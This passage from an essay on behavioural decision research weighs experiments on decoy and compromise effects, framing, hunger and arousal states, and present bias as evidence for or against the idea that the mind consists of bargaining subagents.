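This evidence is disputed as well. Spektor and colleagues write that no study of the rectangle task has found a significant compromise effect, and that the task produces weaker attraction effects than choices between products do. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose by value but inconsistent when they judge perceptual stimuli. The difference might be due to conflicting motives or to the printed numbers that usually accompany products.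 An experimenter could test between these explanations by printing each rectangle's width and height beside it.

### Single agents who learn from the decoy

A buyer with one set of goals may learn from the menu. Emir Kamenica showed in 2008 that uninformed but rational consumers can display attraction or compromise effects in a market with a single seller, because they can learn from the seller's range of products. De Clippel and Eliaz reply that the effects also appear in experiments with no seller to learn from. An experimenter could test Kamenica's explanation by telling people, truthfully, that a computer chose the third bike at random. If the effect comes from reading the seller's intentions, it should disappear.

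The decoy can also give the buyer information, because she is unsure of her own valuations. In a 2019 model by Paulo Natenzon, she first assumes that the values of all the options come from the same bell curve. A and D are so alike that she can easily see A is better, while A and B remain hard to compare. If the curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and she knows only that A beats D, her best estimate of A's value is about 0.56. Her estimate of B's value is still 0, so she buys A, violating regularity without making a mistake. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that a person who calculates values imprecisely can do better by also using simple comparisons of this kind, and that this produces context effects.

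On Natenzon's account, D should lose its influence once the buyer knows what A and B are worth to her, for instance after riding each for a month. On the bargaining model, her two selves would still need D to break their tie. If the attraction effect remained just as strong among experienced riders, that would favour the bargaining model over Natenzon's.

A third single-agent account borrows from neuroscience the idea that the brain scales each value by the values around it. In *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), the value of option x is

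V(x) = Σₙ Σ_y xₙ / (xₙ + yₙ),

where n runs over the attributes and y over the other options. A and B each score 6/10 + 4/10 = 1 against the other. Adding D brings A to 2.21 and B to 2.19. With C instead of D, A scores 2.10, B 2.08 and C 1.82. The formula thus gives both effects, although the margins here are so small that they would matter only if choices were not very noisy. An exact copy of A leaves A and B tied, so the formula alone does not give a similarity effect.

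| Model, applied to the five bikes | Similarity | Attraction | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes take turns | Yes | No | No |
| Selves award points by rank | No | Yes | No |
| Selves bargain | No | Yes | Yes |
| One agent normalises each comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decision field theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usher and McClelland's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model of bargaining selves and the model of a single agent who normalises make the same predictions about these three effects, so we can't use the effects to tell the models apart. The evidence for a simpler kind of scaling is weak. One study of snack choices found that people picked the best snack less often when the worst one on offer was better, but Spektor and colleagues report that one attempt to replicate this failed and that another study found the reverse.

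### Eye movements, layout and time

Noguchi and Stewart tracked people's eye movements during all three kinds of choice (*In the attraction, compromise, and similarity effects, alternatives are repeatedly compared*, 2014). People made a series of comparisons in each choice, usually looking at two options on one attribute at a time, and they compared similar options more often. This fits attention that switches within a choice better than a single subagent controlling the whole choice, because people would not need to keep comparing the options if one attribute decided it. The result does not show that the attributes are subagents, since a single agent who cannot take in six numbers at once would look back and forth in the same way.

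Attention may explain the effects without any bargaining. In simulations, *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) produced all three effects by assuming only that people spend longer comparing options that are more similar.

Spektor and colleagues' review of several experiments shows that the layout of the information also matters. When each option had its own row in a table, people showed attraction and compromise effects but a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed a similarity effect, little or no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. Both layouts gave the same information, so two selves with stable rankings should strike the same bargain in either. The difference in results is therefore evidence against bargaining as a complete explanation. A bounded-rationality account explains it better, because the layout changes which comparisons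 are easy.

Time pressure weakens the attraction and compromise effects, but the similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second to choose. In the most comprehensive study that Spektor and colleagues discuss, which covered eight experiments, the attraction effect was reversed in the fastest choices and took its usual form in slower ones. The similarity effect took its usual form in fast choices and reversed in slower ones.

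In all five studies that Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed, people who showed a stronger attraction effect tended to show a stronger compromise effect (correlations of 0.23 to 0.55) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.26 to −0.55). Spektor and colleagues suggest that shifting attention produces the similarity effect, while explicit comparison, which requires a more precise picture of the options, produces the other two.

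A subagent theorist could read the same results as one part making quick choices alone and the parts reaching a deal when they have time. The two readings predict different results if D is made much worse than A. Spektor and colleagues expect a larger gap to make up for an imprecise impression of the options, so the attraction effect should return even in hurried choices. On the subagent reading, the parts have no time to bargain in hurried choices, so the size of the gap should not matter as long as D still ranks below A on both attributes and above B on quality.

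## Experiments that reword the same choice

Putting product information in rows instead of columns, or changing its wording, can change which product people buy. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

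| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Saves 200 people | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two versions describe the same programmes, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 50 percentage points implies that at least half of the students would have taken the sure programme in the first version and gambled in the second.

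Later experiments confirm this framing effect, at roughly half the size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, in which 63% of people took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss. In 2022 Michael DeKay and colleagues varied the stakes (human lives, money, animals or crops), the numbers and the probabilities, and found an average difference of about 26 points. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), many laboratories repeated the original problem and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries gave almost the same figure.

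### What fixed preferences cannot explain

Someone with one fixed ranking of outcomes who makes random errors should choose the sure programme equally often in both versions, unless the wording affects her errors. The same is true of a group of subagents who vote or take turns in fixed proportions, because the rewording does not change how any subagent ranks the outcomes. A subagent model predicts a framing effect only if the wording changes which subagent decides or how much weight it has.

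People who are indifferent between the programmes could let the wording decide, but the wording should stop mattering when one programme is clearly better. DeKay and colleagues included some pairs with unequal expected values, and the effect of wording held across almost all the features they varied. Indifference is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The leading explanation, prospect theory, needs only one agent. She judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters slightly less than the one before. In Tversky and Kahneman's later version, saving n lives has a value of n^0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities, a one-third chance of saving 600 people is then worth about 12% less than saving 200 for certain, so she chooses the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the same curve makes a two-thirds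 chance of 600 deaths about 5% less bad than 400 certain deaths, so she chooses the gamble.

Prospect theory also gives losses about twice the weight of gains, but this doesn't affect the choice between the programmes in the second version, because it makes both count as twice as bad. The theory assumes that wording sets the reference point, and the other explanations address why it does.

### Information or a competing motive

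The wording itself may tell people something about the options. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that speakers tend to describe things in terms of whatever exceeds their expectations. Someone who calls a cup half full probably expected it to be emptier. An official who says that a programme will save 200 people similarly implies that this is a good result, and a sensible listener takes that into account. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version, and a single agent can choose differently in the two versions without being inconsistent.

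The wording may instead bring a different motive into play. De Martino, Kumaran and colleagues (2006), in *Frames, Biases, and Rational Decision-Making in the Human Brain*, linked the framing effect to activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain often associated with fear. In their task, a participant might receive £50 and then choose between a sure part of it and a gamble on the whole sum. The sure option stated either how much she would "keep" or how much she would "lose". Many researchers concluded that a quick emotional response draws people towards "keep" and away from "lose", and that overriding it takes effort.

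The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that it can be rational to value the same act differently under two descriptions, even when you know they are equivalent. His example is Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murder. Each description gives him a real reason, so it is easy to imagine that one part of him is pious and another loves his daughter. Kühberger replies that this defence is much harder to extend to a project described as having either a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure. I agree, because neither description mentions a value that the other leaves out.

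A fear of loss is also hard to treat as a subagent. In a 1992 model by Sandra Schneider, a single desire for security can make people take the sure gain because it is safe and reject the sure loss because it is unacceptable. If this desire ranked outcomes regardless of wording, it would favour the same programme in both versions. The desire has consistent preferences only if "400 people die" and "200 people are saved" count as different options, but then a single agent could have those preferences too.

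The two explanations do make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If wording carries information | If wording brings in a competing motive |
|---|---|---|
| People watch a coin toss decide the wording | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| The numbers are exact | The effect shrinks if people had read them as minimums | The effect remains |
| One person considers both wordings together | The effect shrinks | The effect remains, and she feels torn |

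### Exact numbers and complete descriptions

Mandel tested his explanation by adding the word "exactly" to the description of the sure programme. The difference between the two versions halved, but with only about 38 people in each condition, a reduction of that size could easily have been chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the exact wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had found the same result in a yearly classroom version that also used "exactly".

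| Experiment | Sure programme, lives saved | Sure programme, deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes over two years, "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply. The larger samples are fairly strong evidence against his explanation but weaker evidence against Sher and McKenzie's, because an official who says that a programme will save exactly 200 people has still chosen to mention the survivors.

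Completing the description has a much larger effect than making it exact. In a 2001 experiment, James Druckman told people that under the sure option 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger and his colleagues also made it disappear by deleting the risky option's two-thirds chance of saving nobody from the description. When people rated each option separately, the wording affected their ratings of the sure option but hardly changed their ratings of the risky one, which already mentions both the good and the bad result.

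Druckman's result fits both explanations. A speaker who mentions both survivors and deaths gives no hint, and a description that includes both triggers a fear of loss equally in either version. The effect of the deletion is harder for prospect theory to explain, because the theory assigns saving nobody a value of zero, so leaving it out should change nothing.

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory, a bounded-rationality account, explains both results by assuming that people reduce the numbers to their gist. They prefer "some people are saved" to "some people are saved or nobody is", so they choose the sure programme. If the risky option no longer mentions saving nobody, both options reduce to "some people are saved", and the gist gives no reason to prefer either. If the sure option also mentions the deaths, it no longer sounds purely good.

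### The same person under both wordings

In the disease problem, each person usually sees only one version, but experiments with money can show each person both. In *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*, Li, Smith and colleagues (2017) gave 143 people in a brain scanner up to 126 choices each, similar to those De Martino and colleagues used. For 92% of the choices, there was an exact counterpart with the other wording. People gambled 55% of the time when the sure option was described as a loss and 37% when it was described as a gain. The researchers excluded 61 people who made too few choices of some kind, such as those who always gambled, so these figures describe only people whose choices varied.

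This is also a reasonable test of the information account. The computer stated exact amounts and switched between "keep" and "lose" throughout, so participants had little reason to think that either word was a recommendation. But nobody told them that the wording was arbitrary, and they might still have read hints into it out of habit. Starlings show a similar effect without any words to interpret. After learning to expect either one food pellet or seven, they chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six, and they were more likely to gamble when they expected seven. However, changing what a bird expects is not the same as rewording its options.

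In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants made half of their choices for a charity instead of themselves. The framing effect was just as large for the charity, and people who showed a strong effect with their own money tended to show one with the charity's (a correlation of 0.59). If the effect came from a part of the mind that protects the person's own interests, it should have been weaker for the charity. A general dislike of losses, or a habit of reading quickly, would apply to both kinds of choice.

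These experiments do not test Sotala's prediction that the effect should weaken when people see both wordings side by side, because the matching choices came up at different times and participants may not have noticed the match. Druckman's complete description doesn't test it either, since people who make only one choice have no inconsistency to correct. A direct test would put both versions on one screen, point out that they are equivalent, and ask people to answer both and say how torn they feel. People who misread one version should correct their answer, while people with two motives might stand by both answers, as Bermúdez's Agamemnon could. Those with two motives should also report more conflict than people who never wavered.

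### Time pressure

Many psychologists explain framing with two systems, one fast and emotional and the other slow and rational. This resembles a model with two subagents, although the systems differ mainly in how they process information and need not have different goals. If the slow system normally corrects the fast one, a tight deadline should make the framing effect larger.

Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, found that wording affected choices more under time pressure, but their eye-tracking data suggest a different reason. A participant with 60 points might choose between a sure option, worded as either keeping 18 or losing 42, and a 30% chance of keeping all 60. Everyone saw 72 such problems in both wordings, once with unlimited time and once with a one-second limit.

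| | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled, no time limit | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
| Gambled, one second | 34% | 64% | 30 points |
| Looked at the gamble first, no time limit | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Looked at the gamble first, one second | 32% | 60% | 28 points |

With one second to choose, people looked at only one option in 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time. They rarely chose an option they had not looked at. The options were pie charts with one shade of grey for gains and another for losses, and which option people looked at first depended on these shades. A sure gain stood out at the edge of their vision. Under time pressure, people were also more likely to look at a gamble first if more of it was in the gain shade. They usually looked no further if the first option had a high expected value, unless it was a sure loss.

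A single agent who looks first at the most promising option and stops if it seems good enough would therefore appear to have a fast emotional system that a slow one has no time to correct. But this explains why the framing effect grows under time pressure better than it explains the effect itself. With unlimited time, people's first look had no significant effect on their choice, yet the wording still shifted choices by 12 points. Even if people always chose the option they had seen in the 12% of trials where they saw only one, the 16-point difference in first looks would account for only about 2 points of that shift.

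The researchers also recorded where people looked without controlling it, so a fear of loss could have directed both their eyes and their choices. An experimenter could test this by showing the two options one after the other, in random order, before starting a one-second countdown. The increase should disappear if selective looking causes it, but persist if a fast emotional part does, because that part would still have the advantage.

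Other studies found that time pressure made framing effects smaller. Roberts and colleagues suggest that deadlines increase the effect when the options are pictures and reduce it when people have to read a lot of text. That would be surprising if a deadline simply put an emotional system in charge. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), another eye-tracking study, again found that people under time pressure looked at less information and showed a larger framing effect. This time they took more risks with losses as well as fewer risks with gains.

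### Fear or low effort

De Martino and colleagues studied brain activity in 20 participants. The amygdala was more active when participants chose in line with the wording. The anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with effort and conflict, was more active when they chose against it. This looked like a fearful part and a controlling part competing for the decision.

If the amygdala caused the framing effect, people without a working one should not show it. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, gave the task to twin sisters with a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One sister gambled 15 percentage points more often with the loss wording, and the other 18. Both were well within the normal range of the 20 women in the comparison group, who averaged about 23. The sisters were born with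 the disease, so other brain regions may have taken over the amygdala's role. Still, the result makes it hard to treat amygdala activity as the sign of a fearful subagent.

Li and colleagues found the same two regions in their much larger sample but interpreted them differently. They compared activity across the whole brain with maps based on more than 8,000 earlier studies. When people followed the wording, their brain activity looked more like resting activity than like emotional activity. When they went against the wording, their brain activity looked like that of people working on a demanding task. On individual trials, resemblance to resting activity predicted that a person would follow the wording, but resemblance to emotional activity did not. People took 1.75 seconds on average to follow the wording and 1.92 seconds to go against it.

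On this reading, the framing effect comes from one agent who sometimes doesn't think very hard. The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues didn't ask participants what they felt, and the network that is active at rest also takes part in thinking about other people. Some later evidence still points to emotion. *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making* reports a smaller framing effect when stimulation made this part of the frontal lobe more excitable than when it made it less excitable, and attributes the difference mainly to a weaker bias towards negative feelings. But weakening a feeling would have the same result whether the feeling belonged to a subagent or to the whole person.

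Low effort does not explain everything either. If it did, larger payoffs should weaken the framing effect, but in a 2002 experiment Kühberger and colleagues found the usual pattern only with larger payoffs. With small payoffs, people gambled whichever wording they saw. Studies have also found no consistent relationship between the framing effect and people's thinking styles. When Hilde Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models in 2023, a hybrid of ideas from several of them described most people's choices best.

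Asking people how conflicted they feel would help show whether a wording effect comes from low effort or from competing motives. Someone who follows the wording because she isn't thinking hard should feel little conflict, and paying her to explain her choice should weaken the effect. If two motives compete, she should feel most torn when they are almost equally strong, whichever one wins, and having to explain her choice would not necessarily change it.

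## Experiments that change the chooser's bodily or emotional state

Making people skip lunch strengthens a motive more directly than rewording a question does. In the 1990s the economist George Loewenstein argued that people in one bodily or emotional state are bad at predicting what they will want in another. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. "Hot" states include hunger, fear, craving and sexual arousal, while "cold" means calm or satisfied. For example, people may say after a huge dinner that they will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat it.

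A change of state can affect choices in two ways. If the woman in the canteen wants fries when hungry and salad when not, her preference for fries should return each time she gets hungry. A noise account doesn't predict this, because random errors should not follow her mealtimes. She may also mispredict what she will want. After a big lunch, for instance, she might order salad for a later meal, when she will be hungry and want fries. Either subagents or a single agent could produce both effects.

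### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, and the delivery was also due at one of those two times. The researchers assumed that people would be satisfied after lunch and hungry by about half past four. When the researchers returned a week later, they asked people which snack they wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

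| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy snack, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy snack, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

Each row describes 50 people, and the last column is calculated from the shares who changed their minds. In the advance choices, expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy snacks by 33 percentage points on average, so people allowed for their future state. But being hungry when choosing also raised the share by 19 points, even though that hunger would pass long before the snack arrived.

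One fixed ranking with random errors does not explain either difference. The study compared different people in different states, so it does not show that any one person's taste for chocolate disappeared and returned. The researchers also did not measure hunger, and tiredness in the late afternoon might have contributed.

### One agent whose tastes depend on her state

A single agent can have state-dependent tastes. Economists write such an agent's utility as u(c, s), where c is what she consumes and s is her state, such as how hungry she is. Suppose a woman in a canteen values fries at 8 when she is hungry and 2 when she has just eaten, and values salad at 6 either way. She will choose fries whenever she is hungry and salad whenever she has just eaten, even though she has only one utility function.

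Her mispredictions need a further assumption. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), proposed that people understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. A person now in state s′ predicts that her utility in a future state s will be

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the bias. At 0 the woman predicts her future tastes correctly, and at 1 she expects them to be the same as her present ones. If she has just eaten and α is 0.4, she expects fries to be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 to her when she is hungry tomorrow. That is less than 6, so she orders the salad. The next day, the fries are worth 8 to her and she regrets her order.

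We can roughly estimate the size of the bias from the snack experiment by treating the percentages choosing unhealthy snacks as utilities. Satisfied people choosing for a hungry afternoon had an α of (78 − 56)/(78 − 26), or about 0.42. For hungry people choosing for a time when they would be satisfied, α was (42 − 26)/(78 − 26), or about 0.31. These figures are only illustrative, because percentages are not really utilities, but both are well below 1. The bias is surprising, since office workers have had thousands of chances to learn how lunch affects their appetite.

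People make a similar mistake about strangers. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask for $4.39. Both groups' guesses were a little over halfway from their own price to the correct one. A general difficulty in imagining other states could explain both kinds of mistake, since misjudging a stranger does not involve a conflict between one's own subagents.

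Projection bias can also make a single agent break her own plans. In another of their examples, a stressed student starts smoking and plans to quit after graduation, but underestimates how addicted she will be by then. She has only one set of goals and fails to quit because her forecast was wrong, but her failure could look like a pleasure-seeking subagent overruling a prudent one.

The theory rules out mistakes about the direction in which people's tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention one possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to noisy surroundings, but they tend to become more irritated.

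### Coats ordered on cold days

Projection bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimated that buyers of cold-weather items were 3.95 percent more likely to return them if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. This fits the idea that buyers who feel cold when they order a coat overestimate how much they will want it later.

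Other explanations also fit purchases that depend on the weather. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. Projection bias could explain this, but so could salience, since a sunny day draws attention to the benefits of a convertible. Buchheim and Kolaska (2016) add in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets* that people may expect today's weather to last. All three explanations need only one agent, and it would be strange to suggest that cold weather puts a subagent that likes coats in charge.

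### Answers given when calm and when aroused

Sexual arousal is a more plausible case for subagents, because people often describe it as being taken over by a different self. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) recruited 35 male students to answer questions on a laptop at home. In the aroused condition, the students masturbated first and could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75% or more. The table shows average answers, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", from the 24 men who took part in both states.

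| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history? | 88 | 69 |
| Tell a woman you love her to improve your chances of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Keep trying for sex after a date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can withdrawal before ejaculation still lead to pregnancy? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

Twelve of the men answered when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again, with at least a day between sessions. Their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.76). This is the most direct evidence here that preferences return when an earlier state returns, because it follows the same people into the aroused state and back. But with only 12 men, a modest lasting change could easily have gone unnoticed.

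The evidence that the men mispredicted themselves is less direct, because the questions were hypothetical in both states. Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge that they couldn't tell which answers were closer to how the men would really behave. Arousal might also have made the men more honest. The researchers reply that honesty should have had its largest effect on the most embarrassing questions, but arousal changed those answers about as much as the others.

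Later studies found smaller effects or none. Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, showed 140 men and women either an erotic film or nature scenes. The questions that followed included slightly modified versions of five of Ariely and Loewenstein's questions about manipulating or pressuring a partner. In the original study, arousal had raised the answers to those five by about 20 points on average. In the 2021 study, people who watched the erotic film scored about 3 points lower than those who watched the nature scenes, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any increase above 2 points.

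The erotic film was a much weaker treatment, though. Its viewers rated their arousal at an average of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 7. Among them, each extra point of arousal went with about 3 points more willingness to pressure a partner, but this could be because the people who became most aroused were different to begin with. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the study with 91 men and women, did find that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original.

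Some claims about hunger have also failed to hold up. An earlier study reported that the smell of freshly baked cookies makes people less sensitive to risk. *An appetite for risk?*, by Festjens, Bruyneel and Dewitte, found no increase in risk-taking in two experiments, one about food and one about money. The evidence that a bodily or emotional state changes what people want from food or sex is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes how they choose in general.

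### What would be left for subagents

If state-dependent tastes and projection bias explain these results, a subagent theorist has to find something they leave out. For example, each state might bring its own beliefs. In Ariely and Loewenstein's study, the men knew as much about pregnancy and disease when aroused as when calm, which counts against this. But Imhoff and Schmidt cite other studies in which sexual desire led people to underestimate the dangers of risky sex. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made future delays seem longer, which made people more impatient for money.

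These results show more than a change of taste, but a single agent's judgement can also vary with her state. The evidence for subagents would be stronger if a whole set of beliefs, memories and intentions disappeared with a state and returned with it. Suppose a woman decides one hungry afternoon to try the bakery across the road, does not think of it after lunch the next day, and heads there as soon as she is hungry again. Even then, hunger might only be reminding her of what she was thinking when she was last hungry.

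Hunger may also affect choices that have nothing to do with food. Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach* reports a University of Dundee study in which people were normally willing to wait 35 days for a reward to double, but only 3 days when hungry. The researchers said hunger made people more impulsive even when their decisions would not relieve it. Either a hungry subagent that takes over every decision or a single agent who becomes less patient when hungry would explain this, but a stronger desire for food would not.

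Another possibility is that a subagent resists plans made in a different state. None of these studies was designed to test this, but Read and van Leeuwen's data allow a rough check. If a hungry subagent resists a satisfied one's plans, hungry people should abandon healthy choices more often when they made them after lunch than when they made them hungry. Among hungry people who had planned to have fruit, 82% of those who planned after lunch abandoned it, as did 82% of those who planned when hungry. There is no sign of resistance in these figures, but the second comes from only 11 people, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

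Earlier plans did have some influence on later choices. People who were satisfied when the snack arrived took an unhealthy one 82% of the time if they had been hungry when they chose in advance, and 70% of the time if they had not. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people used their first choice as an anchor for the second. Subagents with separate plans should not show this carry-over unless each respects what the other has decided.

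Neither hunger nor projection bias explains one change of mind in the same data. Among people who were satisfied both times, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%. These people could have predicted their later wishes from their present appetite, so Read and van Leeuwen do not count the change as an empathy gap. They attribute it to the extra weight people give immediate rewards, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

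A person may also know what she will want and choose something else for her future self. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. To distinguish this from misprediction, an experimenter could ask people both what they expect to want next week and what they want to order for then. If satisfied people expect to want chocolate but order an apple, they are overruling a wish they have foreseen. If they expect to want the apple they order, projection bias is enough to explain the order. Showing people a record of their own past choices should correct orders caused by projection bias, but not orders that overrule a foreseen wish.

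### Cues that trigger a choice

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a sharper model in 2004, in which environmental cues can take a drug user's choices out of her control. In a "cold" mode, she weighs all the consequences of her choices, including the risk of losing control later. Cues that she associates with past use can switch her to a "hot" mode, in which she takes the drug whatever the consequences. The switch becomes more likely the more she has used in the past and the more cues she encounters. An experimenter can observe the cues before the user chooses, so a theorist cannot decide afterwards which mode she was in.

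Suppose a drinker passes a bar every evening, and seeing it puts her in the hot mode half the time. She always drinks in the hot mode and drinks on 20% of evenings in the cold mode, so she drinks on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of evenings overall. If a tax halves her drinking in the cold mode and leaves the hot mode unchanged, the total falls only to 55%. On a route without a bar, the same tax would cut her drinking from 20% to 10% of evenings. A single agent who merely enjoys a drink more after seeing the bar should also respond to the tax on evenings when she passes it, and a high enough price should stop her.

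Bernheim and Rangel also assume that users understand their weakness and try to manage it, so the drinker should be willing to walk further to avoid the bar. Projection bias would make her less willing, because while calm she would underestimate how strong the craving will be. Ariely and Loewenstein cite evidence of this kind of mistake. Heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be received a week later, only about half as highly as addicts still waiting for their maintenance dose.

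Even if the model's predictions about prices and cues were correct, the hot mode might not be a subagent. A subagent needs its own ranking of options, but Bernheim and Rangel give the user only one set of preferences and treat drug use in the hot mode as a mistake, caused by a brain system that exaggerates the coming reward. An experimenter could test for a separate ranking by showing a smoker the cues that usually prompt her to smoke, then asking her to choose between several brands, amounts and waiting times. If she chose consistently, but by a different ranking from the one she follows when calm, the hot mode would at least meet the minimal definition of a subagent. If she took whatever cigarette was nearest, a reflex would explain her behaviour better.

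## Choices between sooner and later rewards

Present bias is economists' term for the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. It may be why some of the office workers in Amsterdam, even when they weren't hungry, dropped their plan to eat fruit.

Suppose a woman prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four weeks. Four weeks later, with nothing else changed, she takes $100 immediately over $110 a week later. Her choices are time-inconsistent because her preference reversed only when the earlier reward became immediate. Someone who discounts every week of waiting at the same rate never does this. If each week of waiting reduces a reward's value by 5%, the $110 is worth $104.50 at the earlier date, so they choose it whether that date is today or four weeks away.

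### Successive selves and simultaneous selves

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described a time-inconsistent person as a series of selves, one for each moment. Today's self makes a plan, but tomorrow's self has its own priorities and may revise it. If today's self foresees this, it can bind later selves or settle for a plan they will carry out.

In 1997, David Laibson popularised quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simple formula for how a person's successive selves value rewards. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of βδᵗ. A lower δ represents greater ordinary impatience, and a lower β represents stronger present bias. With β = 0.85 and δ = 1, a person values $110 next week at $93.50, so she takes $100 now. When both payments are in the future, β reduces their values by the same proportion, so she prefers the $110.

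Each self in these two models exists at a single moment. It has a consistent ranking, so it meets the minimal definition of a subagent, but only one self is present at a time, so the selves can't vote or feel torn. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, by contrast, a lasting planner coexists with a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can make the doers feel guilty about spending, or set rules that limit them. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model also combines one long-run self with a new short-run self in each period. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but this takes self-control, and the model represents the effort as a loss of utility.

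If self-control gets harder the more of it a person is already using, the dual-self model predicts that someone concentrating on a hard task will give in to temptation more easily. Laibson's formula does not imply this. But a single agent with limited attention might behave the same way.

### Present bias from disagreement alone

All four models include a self that favours the present. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that present bias can arise without one. A group of consistent members will be present-biased if they discount the future at different rates and the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The members can be people in a household or motives within one person.

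Suppose a person gives equal weight to two subagents. With each period of delay, one values a reward half as much, while the other values it nine-tenths as much.

| Periods until the reward | Impatient subagent | Patient subagent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 |

If she is offered 10 units of utility now or 13.5 next period, she takes the 10, because the 13.5 is worth 13.5 × 0.70 = 9.45 to her now. If both rewards are one period further away, the 10 is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7 and the 13.5 is worth 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so she prefers to wait for the larger reward.

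The impatient subagent prefers the 10 in both choices, and the patient one prefers the 13.5. In the immediate choice, the impatient subagent would lose 3.25 units by waiting, while the patient one would gain only 2.15. When both rewards move back a period, the impatient subagent's loss shrinks by half, to 1.63, but the patient one's gain shrinks by only a tenth, to 1.94. The impatient subagent discounts later rewards more steeply, so it has less influence over distant choices.

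Jackson and Yariv proved that this happens with any fixed weights on the members, provided that at least two members with different discount factors have nonzero weight and all members value a reward equally when it arrives. If the members have equal weight and their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward delayed by one, two or three periods is worth 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 as much to the group as an immediate one, and so on for longer delays. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting.

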